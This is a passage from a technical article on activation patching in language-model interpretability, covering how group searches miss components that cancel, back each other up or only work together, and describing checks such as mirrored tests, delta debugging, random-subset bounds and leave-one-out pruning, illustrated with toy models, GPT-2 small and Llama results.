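With cancellation, components 1 and 2 have effects of 1 and −1, and effects add, so all eight components together have an effect of 0 and the search stops after one query. If component 6 also had an effect of 3, the search would continue, but only among components 5–8, because 1–4 would still have a combined effect of 0. A best-first search would leave 1–4 until last instead of discarding them. With 15 queries, enough to test every group in the tree, it would patch components 1 and 2 separately and find both.

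Redundancy is harder to deal with. Suppose the model gives the right answer as long as component 1 or component 2 has its clean activation. Patching either one alone has no effect, but patching both has an effect of 1, which is entirely due to their interaction. The search measures an effect of 1 for all eight components, for components 1–4 and for the pair, then 0 for each member of the pair. After seven queries, it has traced the effect to two components and can't narrow it further. A careful researcher would report the pair, but hierarchical patching as published returns only single components, so it would list 1 and 2 with effects of 0.

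If the redundant components are 1 and 5, the search stops even earlier, after three queries. Patching all eight components together still has an effect of 1, but patching either half has an effect of 0, because it leaves the redundant component in the other half clean. The only sign of a problem is that the effects of the halves don't add up to the effect of the whole. A larger budget doesn't help, because none of the smaller groups in the search contains both components.

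Most random groupings separate a redundant pair early. Randomly splitting a large set into halves separates a given pair about half the time, and splitting it into thirds separates the pair about two-thirds of the time. With 17 top-level blocks, as in the best random tree for GPT-2 small's neurons, the chance is about 94%. That search never patches the whole model at once, so the researcher wouldn't see the discrepancy either.

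Joint necessity violates additivity just as much, but it doesn't mislead the search here. Suppose the model needs the clean activations of both 1 and 5. Patching either one spoils the answer, so each has an effect of 1, and so do the two together. The interaction is −1. Both halves have an effect of 1, and the search finds both components in 11 queries. Patching all eight separately would take fewer, but only because the example is so small. The search would miss component 5 only if it inferred the second half's effect by subtracting the first half's effect from the total, which gives 1 − 1 = 0.

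### The same components under denoising

Let D(S) be the denoising effect of a group S, meaning how much the loss falls when the researcher restores S in the corrupted run. In the toy model, every component has either its clean or its corrupted activation, so restoring S in the corrupted run is the same as patching everything outside S in the clean run. It follows that

D(S) = I(all eight) − I(everything outside S).

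If components 1 and 5 are redundant, D(1–4) is 1 − 0 = 1, because restoring component 1 is enough. If the model needs both, D(1–4) is 1 − 1 = 0, because component 5 is still corrupted. Corrupting components 1–4 in an otherwise clean run would give the opposite results, 0 for redundancy and 1 for joint necessity.

| Case | Direction | All eight | 1–4 | 5–8 | Each important component alone | What the search finds |
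|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation between 1 and 2 | Noising | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 and −1 | Nothing |
| | Denoising | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 and −1 | Nothing |
| Redundancy between 1 and 2 | Noising | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | Only the pair |
| | Denoising | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 1 | Both components |
| Redundancy between 1 and 5 | Noising | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | Nothing below the whole set |
| | Denoising | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | Both components |
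| Joint necessity of 1 and 5 | Noising | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | Both components |
| | Denoising | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | Nothing below the whole set |

Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same reversal for logic gates, recommending noising to find the inputs of an AND gate and denoising to find those of an OR gate. Neither noising nor denoising helps with cancellation.

The formula for D(S) fails when components feed into each other, and joint necessity can then look different. Suppose component 5 only passes on what it receives from component 1. Under noising, this looks the same as joint necessity, because patching either component interrupts the signal. Under denoising, restoring component 1 also restores component 5, and restoring component 5 makes component 1 irrelevant, so a search finds both. A denoising search has trouble when a later component combines two separate inputs, as in the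 "Nobel Peace" example.

### When a group effect of zero clears the members

There is a condition under which discarding a group with no effect is at least partly safe. Suppose that patching more components never reduces the effect, so that

I(S) ≤ I(T) whenever T contains every member of S.

Patching nothing has an effect of 0. Now take a group G with I(G) = 0, and let S be any set of its members. Then

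0 ≤ I(S) ≤ I(G) = 0,

so I(S) = 0. Every member of G therefore has an individual effect of 0. Every pair of members has a joint effect of 0, so their interaction is 0 − 0 − 0 = 0. The same goes for interactions among three or more members, which are sums and differences of effects that are all 0.

The argument doesn't cover interactions with components outside the group. If a is in G and b isn't, then I(a) = 0, and the interaction between them is

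σ(a, b) = I({a, b}) − I(b).

The condition implies that this can't be negative, but it can be large. In the toy model with redundant components 1 and 5, the condition holds and components 1–4 have an effect of 0, but component 1 has an interaction of 1 with component 5. So under this condition, redundancy is the only pairwise interaction a discarded group can have with an outside component.

In practice, a search discards groups with small effects rather than effects of exactly zero. If I(G) is at most τ, then by the same reasoning no member has an effect above τ, and no two members have an interaction larger than τ in magnitude.

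Real models often violate the condition. A single component with a negative effect is enough to violate it, because patching that component lowers the effect from 0 to a negative value. GPT-2 small also violates it. In the experiment by Vaidvanathan and colleagues described earlier, patching all 144 attention heads had a smaller effect than patching just 26 of them.

Components in the same group can still cancel under a metric that can't be negative. Heimersheim and Nanda mention a proposal to use KL divergence from the clean output, which counts any change as a positive effect, whether it helps or harms the right answer. But if patching a second component undoes the change caused by patching the first, the output matches the clean output again and the KL divergence falls back to zero.

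### An image search that can discard regions safely

*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* describes a case where discarding groups introduces no error. Its method, h-Shap, hides parts of an image by replacing them with average pixel values from the training data. The result assumes that the classifier gives a positive answer exactly when the visible part of the image contains at least one important feature. A classifier that labels a blood smear as infected if it contains at least one infected cell comes close to meeting this condition.

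h-Shap divides the image into quadrants and runs the classifier on all 16 combinations of visible and hidden quadrants. It uses the results to calculate each quadrant's Shapley value. A quadrant without an important feature makes no difference in any of the combinations, so its value is exactly 0. A quadrant with an important feature makes a difference at least when it is the only one visible, so its value is positive. h-Shap discards the quadrants with a value of 0 and splits the others in the same way, with the rest of the image hidden. If each split produces γ parts, finding k important regions among n takes at most

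2^γ · k · log_γ(n) runs of the classifier.

For an image of 4,096 regions split into quadrants, this takes 96 runs for one important region and 960 for ten. Showing each region by itself would take 4,096 runs.

The assumption allows plenty of redundancy. For example, if two infected cells are in different quadrants, hiding one quadrant at a time would miss both. h-Shap finds them because it also shows each quadrant with everything else hidden, which is a form of denoising. On synthetic images that counted as positive if they contained a cross, its accuracy was the same with one cross as with six.

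The guarantee fails when the regions are smaller than the object. On malaria images, h-Shap's maps broke down when the smallest regions were 5 pixels wide, because the classifier can't recognise a cell from such a small piece. It needs several pieces at once, and a denoising search misses pieces that are all needed together.

For a language model, the equivalent assumption would be that restoring any one important component is enough to restore the answer. The head that copies "Nobel" is a counterexample, and so is any other component whose output is useful only when combined with something else.

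### What patching each component separately misses

Individual patching can also miss important components, so its results are not always the right standard for judging a group search. They are a reasonable standard when effects cancel, since patching the eight components one by one reveals the effects of 1 and −1 that the group search missed. But when two components are redundant, all eight individual patches have an effect of 0, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that none of the components matter. A single query on all eight shows that some of them do. If the redundant components are in the same small group, a few more queries identify the pair.

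The usual definition of importance leaves out this advantage. Kramár and colleagues judge each method by how quickly it finds the components with the largest individual effects. Redundant components have small individual effects, so they count as unimportant. By this definition, exhaustive patching can't miss an important component, and detecting a redundant pair doesn't count in a group search's favor.

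Patching every pair of components would find redundant pairs, but the number of pairs grows quickly. There are 28 pairs among eight components, 10,296 among GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and about 680 million among its neurons. Testing every pair would still miss a set of three components if any one of them were enough to preserve the answer.

A component can also cancel part of its own effect. Its output may raise the right answer's score directly while causing later components to lower it. Patching correctly measures the sum of the direct and indirect effects, but a gradient estimate can be far too small. For example, if the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.95, the total is 0.05. If the estimate overstates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, which is 20 times too small. Kramár and colleagues found neurons like this among attribution patching's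 most serious misses. Two of them had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects.

### Negative and backup heads in GPT-2 small

Cancellation and redundancy both occur in the circuit for indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small picks the right name in this task. The circuit has 26 attention heads, and three of them, called name movers, copy that name to the output.

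Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being overconfident when it is wrong. Layer 10 contains one name mover and one negative name mover. Heads in the same layer can't respond to each other, so patching the whole attention block makes the direct effects of these two at least partly cancel. Heimersheim and Nanda call negative heads an unsolved problem for judging circuits. A circuit with only half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones may appear to recover the model's full performance.

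The circuit also contains backup name movers, which normally don't copy the name to the output but start to when Wang and colleagues knock out the regular name movers. A backup head would therefore seem to have little to do with the task if patched by itself, and its presence makes the regular name movers look less important than they are.

MLP blocks showed a similar pattern. Knocking out any one of the 11 blocks after the first left the model able to do the task well, but knocking out all 11 made it fail. The blocks may be redundant, but small effects that add up, or general damage from replacing so much of the model, would give the same result. Wang and colleagues left the role of the MLP blocks for later work.

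### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured how much later layers compensate for a missing one. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP block with its output on other prompts, then measured how later blocks' direct contributions to the model's top answer changed.

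In the paper's examples, one later attention block contributed more than before, a change named the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which lower the top answer's score in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. At middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Wang and colleagues suggested that models learn backup behaviour because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

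Partial compensation harms a search less than the perfect redundancy in the toy model. Suppose that patching component A would lower the right answer's score by 1 if a later component B did not raise it back by 0.7. B is inactive on both prompts, so patching it alone has no effect. Patching A alone lowers the score by 0.3, and patching both lowers it by 1, because the patch keeps B inactive. A threshold search with a cut-off of 0.5 discards A's group if B is in another group. A best-first search still ranks A's group above groups with no effect, although many unrelated groups with effects above 0.3 may come first.

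McGrath and colleagues discovered the effect while trying to automate ablation studies. They warn that ranking components by their ablation effects doesn't fully reflect how the intact model works, but note that an automated method can still get some signal because the compensation is incomplete.

MLP blocks that lower the top answer's score create a different kind of interaction. Suppose A adds 10 to the right answer's score on the clean prompt and nothing on the corrupted prompt, and B subtracts 30% of whatever A adds. The clean score is 7. If we measure effects as drops in this score, they are:

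- 7 for patching A, because B then has nothing to subtract from
- −3 for patching B, because the score rises to 10
- 7 for patching both, because neither contributes anything

If the effects were additive, the pair's effect would be 7 − 3 = 4. It is instead 7, the same as A's effect alone, because the interaction prevents B from cancelling part of A's effect. A search finds A whether or not B is in the same group, although it measures A's effect as 7 rather than 10. It can still miss B, because adding B to A's group doesn't change the group's effect.

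### Compensation as a constant opposing force

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most apparent repair is this second kind of interaction. In their view, the later component was already opposing the earlier one in the intact model, and the ablation only removes what it was opposing.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether a statement was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect of the difference between true and false statements. The researchers changed the activations of these neurons in steps from their clean values to their corrupted ones. At each step, they measured the contributions of 81 later units, including MLP neurons and directions inside attention heads.

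For 68 of the 81 units, the contribution changed reliably and almost linearly with the core's signal. Lines fitted to three of the steps also predicted two other steps fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. This is evidence against a backup that stays off until the signal falls below some level. Of the 68 units, 52 were counterweights, which opposed the core less as its signal weakened. The other 16 contributed less as the signal weakened, as we would expect from later links in a chain.

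The proportion of counterweights isn't an estimate of how common they are in general, because the sample included only units that promote or suppress words for "true" and "false", and only one task was studied in these models. A similar pattern did appear in GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, where seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

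The core neurons also interacted. In the models with two core neurons, weakly disturbing both changed the later units by more than the sum of the changes from disturbing each one alone. Ahmad and colleagues explain that when only one neuron is disturbed, the other still carries part of the signal.

### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

Some layers partly cancel each other on ordinary text, even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's vector tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity between neighbours was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. Layers further apart didn't generally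 oppose each other.

This average cancellation is modest for a search that patches windows of consecutive layers. If two layers write vectors of equal length, a cosine similarity of −0.2 makes their sum about 11% shorter than it would be with unrelated directions. But the cancellation is uneven. Patrawala and colleagues estimated how each layer responds to small changes in its input. They found that each layer almost completely reverses some of the directions that the previous layer writes and reinforces others. A component that writes mostly in a reversed direction could therefore have a much smaller effect than its output suggests.

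The later layer also adjusts to the earlier one. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing vector, especially early in the model. This resembles the Hydra effect, although they caution that the mechanism may be different.

These measurements don't show how often cancellation hides an important component, because the reversed content may be irrelevant to the answer. No such opposition appeared in GPT-2. Much of the research on circuits uses GPT-2, so it may underestimate how much neighbouring layers cancel in newer models.

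### Neurons that can replace each other

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) tests every combination of neurons in a small group. It first uses gradient scores to find groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly matter on the same prompts. One group has six neurons, each in a different layer, and makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Setting all six to zero on prompts ending in "an" changed the predictions substantially, with a median KL divergence of 4.99. Removing six random neurons changed most predictions very little.

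For the detailed test, they used 100 prompts on which the community was important. They set all other MLP neurons in the same six layers to zero, except four that matter on a large share of all prompts. They then removed each of the community's 64 subsets in turn.

| Community neurons removed | Mean KL divergence from the clean output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06–0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
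| Those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All except the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 behaves much like a redundant component in the toy model. Removing it alone makes almost no difference, but restoring it alone after removing all six neurons lowers the KL divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, a reduction of about 85%. Noising would therefore miss this neuron, while denoising would find it. However, removing just two or three of the right neurons causes a large change, so the redundancy is limited.

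The way a search forms its groups determines which of the six neurons it patches together. A search that starts with single layers would patch only one of them at a time, while a window covering layers 12 to 14 would include three. If a search divided the neurons into 17 random blocks, those in layers 5 and 14 would be in the same block only about 6% of the time.

The figures come from a model in which most of the MLP neurons in six layers were already set to zero, so a single neuron might be more or less important in the intact model. Zeroing a neuron can also have a different effect from giving it the value it has on a corrupted prompt. Communities like these explain only part of what the model does. On about 90% of the prompts tested, Shilov and colleagues found no community of up to 128 neurons that accounted for even one layer's contribution.

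Not every community is redundant. Another, with seven neurons, helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text, and removing just one of those neurons raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. If that neuron has a similar effect in the intact model, a noising search should find it with almost any grouping, unless another component in its group cancels the effect.

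## Ways to catch components that the search has missed

A search produces a short list of components and leaves many more that it never patched individually. Patching each of those would use up the computation that the search saved, and it still wouldn't reveal redundant pairs. Several other checks need less computation, but each catches only some kinds of miss. Most of them deal with redundancy, while cancellation mainly needs checks that use random groups.

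### Comparing a group with its parts

As described earlier, a search that patches every sub-group of a group it splits can check additivity without extra queries. For a group S with sub-groups S₁, S₂ and so on, the gap is

I(S) − (I(S₁) + I(S₂) + …).

For the redundant components 1 and 5 in the toy model, the gap at the first split is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. The check misses both effects that cancel additively and interactions inside a sub-group that the search never splits.

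Published measurements allow the same comparison. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies how a small language model, Pythia-1b, picks the right verb after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". Five neurons in the circuit lower the model's preference for the right verb. Replacing any one of them with its average activation raised that preference by between 2.7% and 7.0%, and replacing all five raised it by 24.7%. Since the smallest individual increase was 2.7% and the largest was 7.0%, the five must add up to between 17.8% and 30.7%. The joint increase falls within that range, so it gives no sign of a strong interaction.

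A gap shows that two sub-groups A and B interact, but not which components are responsible. To find them, the researcher can halve A, then patch one half alone and together with B. These two queries give the interaction between that half and B. In the pairwise model, subtracting this from the interaction between A and B gives the interaction for the other half. The researcher keeps whichever half has the larger interaction, repeats until one component of A is left, and then halves B in the same way. Finding one redundant pair this way, starting from the two halves of GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons, takes about 60 queries.

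This can go wrong if the redundant set has three components. Suppose any one of them is enough to preserve the answer, and two are in A and the third is in B. If the next split separates the two in A, patching either half of A together with B has no effect, because one component is still clean. A researcher who measures only one half and subtracts would then wrongly attribute the whole interaction to the other half.

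### Retesting discarded groups

Some components matter only once another component has stopped working. To find them, the researcher patches the set F of components already found and measures how much each discarded group G adds:

I(F ∪ G) − I(F).

In the pairwise model, this is I(G) plus every interaction between a member of G and a member of F. In the earlier example of partial compensation, patching A lowered the right answer's score by 0.3, patching B did nothing, and patching both lowered it by 1. If the search has found A, the retest measures an effect of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for B's group. Wang and colleagues found GPT-2 small's backup name movers in a similar way.

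When the hierarchical search for ten neurons uses its maximum of 227 queries, it splits 70 groups, finds the ten neurons and discards 147 groups. Retesting the discarded groups one by one takes 147 queries, plus more to search any group that now has an effect. The researcher can use fewer queries by first merging the discarded groups into larger ones.

If both members of a redundant pair had no effect in the original search, F contains neither, so the retest doesn't find them. It also doesn't separate components whose effects cancel within G. The retest can fail when patching F alone ruins the answer, because patching G can then make it only slightly worse. Patching only part of F at a time reduces this problem. A retest can also hide the effect of a component that opposes A, because patching A leaves it nothing to oppose. The researcher should therefore add the retest's results to the original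 ones, not replace them.

Yao and colleagues used a related retest to find which neurons feed into which attention heads. They patched a neuron, then patched it again while blocking its influence on one head. The part of the effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. This helps when the search returns two components whose joint effect is smaller than the sum of their individual effects, because it shows whether one only passes on the other's signal.

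### Repeating the search with new groups

If a new shuffle puts n components in equal groups of g, the chance that two particular components share a group is

(g − 1)/(n − 1),

because g − 1 of the n − 1 places open to the second component are in the first one's group. Among the 81 components in the earlier example, this is 32.5% for blocks of 27, 10% for blocks of nine and 2.5% for blocks of three. For GPT-2 small's neurons in 17 top-level blocks, it is about 5.9%.

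Two components that cancel each other out are a problem only when they share a block. With 17 blocks, two independent shuffles both put them in the same block about 0.35% of the time. Repeating the whole search once with a new shuffle takes up to 227 queries and is therefore a good check for cancelling pairs.

Shuffling components between blocks is a poor check for redundant pairs, because these have an effect only when both components are in the same block. It takes 50 shuffles to have a 95% chance that a given pair shares a block at least once. The researcher needs to repeat only the top-level patches for each shuffle, but this still takes 50 × 17 = 850 queries.

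Patching the original blocks two at a time takes less compute and doesn't depend on chance. Seventeen blocks form 136 pairs, and any two components in different blocks are patched together in one of them. Finding redundant sets of three means patching three blocks at a time, which gives 680 combinations. In these tests, the researcher should keep the already identified components at their clean values, or their effects will dominate the results. The patches are two or three times as large as before, so small effects and interactions add up more.

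### Searching in both directions

A second search with denoising catches redundant components that noising misses, while the noising search still catches components that only work together. Adding the second search roughly doubles the number of queries and doesn't help find components whose effects cancel out.

Both searches miss some components even without cancellation. Suppose the model needs component c together with either a or b. Noising finds c but not a or b, because each backs up the other. Denoising finds nothing, since restoring c alone doesn't help, and neither does restoring a or b while c is corrupted.

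Retesting the discarded groups with denoising solves this. The researcher restores c, which noising has already found, together with each discarded group in turn. Restoring either a's group or b's group along with c brings back the answer. The same retest with noising would find nothing, because patching c already breaks the behaviour.

Gradient scores may be less useful for ordering components in a denoising search. Kramár and colleagues found that AtP*, their improved version of attribution patching, looked notably worse on indirect object identification when they measured true effects by denoising, and they had no satisfactory explanation for this.

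### Mirrored tests

In factor screening, researchers can pair each run with a mirror-image run that swaps every factor's high and low settings. The equivalent in patching is to measure a set S and then its complement Sᶜ, which contains every component outside S.

To see why this removes pairwise interactions, let x be +1 for a patched component and −1 for a clean one. If the metric L depends only on individual components and pairs, it has the form

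L = β₀ + (sum of βₐxₐ over all components) + (sum of βₐᵦxₐxᵦ over all pairs).

In the mirrored run, every x changes sign. A product of two x's stays the same, because the two sign changes cancel. Subtracting the mirrored run from the original therefore removes β₀ and every pairwise term:

I(S) − I(Sᶜ) = 2(sum of βₐ inside S) − 2(sum of βₐ outside S).

The run with everything patched is the mirror image of the clean run, so its effect, I(all), is 2 times the sum of all the βₐ. Adding this and dividing by 2 gives

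M(S) = ½[I(S) − I(Sᶜ) + I(all)] = 2(sum of βₐ inside S).

This mirrored effect is exactly additive in the pairwise model. For a single component, it equals the component's individual effect plus half the sum of its interactions with the others, so each interaction is split equally between the two components involved. The table shows the formula applied to the toy model with eight components.

| Case | I(1–4) | I(5–8) | I(all) | M(1–4) | M(5–8) |
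|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation between 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Redundancy between 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Redundancy between 1 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Joint necessity of 1 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |

A search that ranks groups by M finds both components in the last three cases. It does not distinguish redundancy from joint necessity, so the researcher has to look at the unmirrored effects to tell them apart.

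We can also apply the formula to the GPT-2 small heads that Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched. Patching the circuit had an effect of 4.75, patching the other heads had an effect of 1.44, and patching all of them had an effect of 3.68. This gives mirrored effects of 3.50 for the circuit and 0.19 for the other heads, which add up to the total effect apart from rounding.

Mirroring roughly doubles the number of queries, because each measurement needs a second query for the complement. The first split into halves needs no extra queries, because each half is the other's complement. Later in the search, the complement is almost the whole model, and a model with all neurons patched except one may no longer do anything like the original task.

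Mirroring doesn't remove three-way interactions, because a product of three x's changes sign in the mirrored run. Additive cancellation also remains, as the first row shows. Mirroring can also cause new misses. If patching a component has an effect of 1 normally but −1 when another component is already patched, its mirrored effect is 0.

### Delta debugging

Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002) developed delta debugging to reduce an input that crashes a program to a small part that still crashes it. For patching, the equivalent is to start with a set that has a large effect and look for a small subset that keeps it. The method works as follows:

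1. Divide the set into two parts and patch each part. If one has the effect, continue with that part.
2. If no part has the effect by itself, patch the set without each part in turn. If the effect survives, drop the part left out.
3. If neither step makes the set smaller, divide it into twice as many parts and try again. Stop when every part is a single component and dropping any of them loses the effect.

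This method differs from hierarchical patching in its second step, which can keep two components together even when they are in different parts. Here is the search for the redundant components 1 and 5 among eight, leaving out repeated queries.

| Current set | Sets patched | Effects | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 1–8 | 1 | Divide into halves |
| 1–8 | 1–4; 5–8 | 0, 0 | Divide into quarters |
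| 1–8 | 1–2; 3–4; 5–6; 7–8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Leave out one quarter at a time |
| 1–8 | all except 1–2; all except 3–4 | 0, 1 | Drop 3 and 4 |
| 1, 2, 5–8 | all except 5–6; all except 7–8 | 0, 1 | Drop 7 and 8 |
| 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1; 2; 5; 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Leave out one component at a time |
| 1, 2, 5, 6 | all except 1; all except 2 | 0, 1 | Drop 2 |
| 1, 5, 6 | all except 5; all except 6 | 0, 1 | Drop 6 |

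After 19 queries, only components 1 and 5 are left. If the model instead needs both components, noising finds an effect in the first half and the method returns component 1 alone. Denoising would find the pair in the same 19 queries.

Finding a single redundant pair among GPT-2 small's neurons would take at most about 120 queries if nothing else had an effect. In the worst case, a search over n components takes n² + 3n queries. For GPT-2 small's neurons, that is about 1.36 billion, twice the number needed to patch every pair.

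Delta debugging returns only one set of components per run. To find others, the researcher has to disable that set, for example by leaving one of its members clean, and run the method again. The method can't start if cancellation brings the initial effect down to zero. It can also return unimportant neurons when many small effects add up. If every neuron has an effect of 0.001 and the threshold is 0.5, it might return about 500 of them, since dropping any one could bring the total below the threshold.

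### Learning which sets interact

A researcher who expects redundancy can design the whole search around it. The components can be treated as points in a graph, with an edge between every two that back each other up. If no component has an individual effect, a group has an effect exactly when it contains both ends of an edge. Finding the redundant pairs then means learning a hidden graph by testing which sets of points contain an edge.

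Finding one edge takes two binary searches. In the toy model, the researcher first patches components 1–4, which has no effect. Patching 1–6 and then 1–5 does have an effect, so component 5 must belong to the pair. The researcher keeps 5 patched and adds 1–2, then only 1. Both have an effect, so the other member is component 1. The two searches take five queries after the initial one on all eight components, compared with 18 for delta debugging. They take about 32 queries for GPT-2 small's neurons.

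To find the next edge, the researcher tests sets that contain no known edge, so any effect must come from a new one. Angluin and Chen showed that an adaptive method can learn a graph with m edges among n points in a number of queries proportional to m log n. No method could do much better when edges are rare. With about 680 million possible pairs of neurons, finding ten redundant pairs with yes/no tests takes at least 272 queries, by the counting argument used for group testing.

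Angluin and Chen also studied hypergraphs, where an edge can contain more than two points. In patching, this covers cases where any one of three or more components is enough. Their bounds on the number of queries grow exponentially with the size of these sets, so the approach is practical only for small sets.

The main requirement is that adding components to a patch never removes an effect. Cancellation between components violates this requirement. Components with individual effects are also a problem because every group that contains one tests positive, so the researcher has to find them first and leave them unpatched.

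### Bounding what remains with random subsets

None of these checks puts a limit on how large a missed effect might be. Kramár and colleagues describe a statistical test that does. They propose it as a follow-up to gradient estimates, but it works the same way after a coarse-to-fine search. The researcher sets aside the top components and patches random subsets of the rest:

1. Draw a prompt pair at random.
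2. Include each remaining component in the patch independently with probability p, such as 0.01 or 0.03.
3. Measure the effect of the whole subset, and repeat this m times.
4. For each component, calculate the average effect ī₊ of the subsets that contained it and the average ī₋ of those that didn't, along with their standard deviations s₊ and s₋ and the numbers of subsets m₊ and m₋.

If effects are additive, the other components contribute equally to both averages, apart from chance, so ī₊ − ī₋ estimates the component's individual effect. Every query provides information about every component. Each draw can use any one prompt pair, so the researcher doesn't have to patch each subset on every pair.

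The next step tests whether a missed component could have an effect of at least θ. It uses Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the two groups have the same variance:

t = (θ − |ī₊ − ī₋|) / √(s₊²/m₊ + s₋²/m₋).

The null hypothesis is that the component has an effect of at least θ, the reverse of the usual assumption of no effect. A larger t is stronger evidence against such an effect. The p-value is the probability of a t at least as large as the one observed if the true effect were θ. It comes from a t-distribution whose degrees of freedom depend on the variances and sizes of both samples.

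To cover all the remaining components, the researcher takes the largest of their p-values. This needs no correction for the number of tests. If some component has an effect of at least θ, its own p-value falls below 0.01 at most 1% of the time, so the largest p-value can't fall below 0.01 more often than that. The smallest θ for which the largest p-value is below 0.01 is therefore a 99% upper bound on the effect of any single missed component. An appendix to the paper describes the bound as the largest such θ, but that must be a slip, because any larger θ would pass too.

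Suppose, for example, that p = 0.03, that the researcher draws 10,000 subsets, and that the subsets' effects have a standard deviation of 0.5. Each component is in about 300 subsets, and its estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.029. A component with an estimate of exactly zero would have an upper bound of about 0.07. But among 36,864 neurons with no effect, the largest estimate would be about 4.2 standard errors from zero by chance, which raises the overall bound to about 0.19. Drawing four times as many subsets would halve this bound.

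Kramár and colleagues tried the test on components outside AtP*'s top 1,024. In one example, the bound settled fairly early near the effect of the largest missed component. In another, which covered a distribution of prompts, no missed component had a large effect, and the bound kept falling as they added samples. The test on the distribution took much less compute than verifying the top 1,024 components on every prompt pair.

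The bound depends on the subset effects being roughly normal and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues found that this tended to hold, and suggest resampling the data as an alternative that is more reliable but takes more computation. The estimates also need to be close to unbiased. In the pairwise model, ī₊ − ī₋ is off on average by p times the sum of the component's interactions with all the others. If a neuron has an interaction of −0.0001 with each of the other 36,863 neurons, this shifts its estimate by about −0.11 when p = 0.03, so the test could miss a real effect of 0.11. A smaller p reduces the bias but requires more subsets, because each component appears in fewer of them.

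Joint effects can be much larger than 0.19 without violating the bound, which applies only to individual effects. For example, a redundant pair might have no individual effects and a joint effect of 1. A random subset contains both components with probability p², or about nine times in 10,000 draws. The joint effect therefore raises each component's estimate by only 0.03, about one standard error, which is impossible to tell from noise. Collecting 300 subsets that contain a particular pair would take about 333,000 draws, and there are 680 million pairs to test.

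### Leave-one-out checks

In a leave-one-out check, the researcher removes each component from the final list in turn and tests whether the rest still account for the behaviour. This shows which reported components are unnecessary and can reveal interactions among them, but it doesn't find missing ones.

Yao and colleagues used this procedure to reduce a circuit in Pythia-1b from 21 neurons and one attention head to 18 neurons and the same head. In each round, they tested the removal of each remaining neuron in turn, evaluating the circuit on 400 prompt pairs each time, and then dropped the neuron that made the least difference. Three rounds took 21 + 20 + 19 = 60 evaluations. Both members of a redundant pair can look unnecessary at first, but once one is dropped, the other becomes necessary. Re-evaluating the remaining neurons in each round therefore keeps the procedure from dropping both.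 It can still remove a genuine backup, and Yao and colleagues don't claim that their circuit is the smallest or best possible.

They also checked for missed neurons among the roughly 115,000 in the layers and positions they were studying. They left the circuit intact and replaced all the other neurons' activations with those from sentences whose subject had the opposite grammatical number. The model's preference for the right verb barely changed, from 3.48 to 3.54 in log probability. This test could still have missed backup neurons, because they may affect the output only when the circuit is disrupted.

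A second comparison tests for backups more directly. Replacing the circuit's activations with averages removed 78% of the preference, and replacing those of all the neurons and the head removed 83%, so the other neurons accounted for only about five more percentage points once the circuit was disabled. The comparison covers only those layers and positions, and Yao and colleagues report that another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry the subject's number.

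A leave-one-out check can approve a circuit that is much too large. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with XOR, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. Suppose the model should output x₂, and the proposed circuit XORs the outputs of three components, one that computes x₂ and two that each compute x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel out. Removing any one component makes the circuit wrong on some inputs, so the check approves all three, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves a correct one-component circuit.

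Removing components one at a time until no single one can be removed takes up to about n² evaluations for n components, and a pair might still be removable together. Hadad and colleagues prove that one pass of n evaluations rules out every removable subset if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that a circuit that reproduces the behaviour still does so when components are added. If a removable subset remained at the end, each of its members would have been removable when the pass reached it, because the circuit then contained every component of the final circuit.

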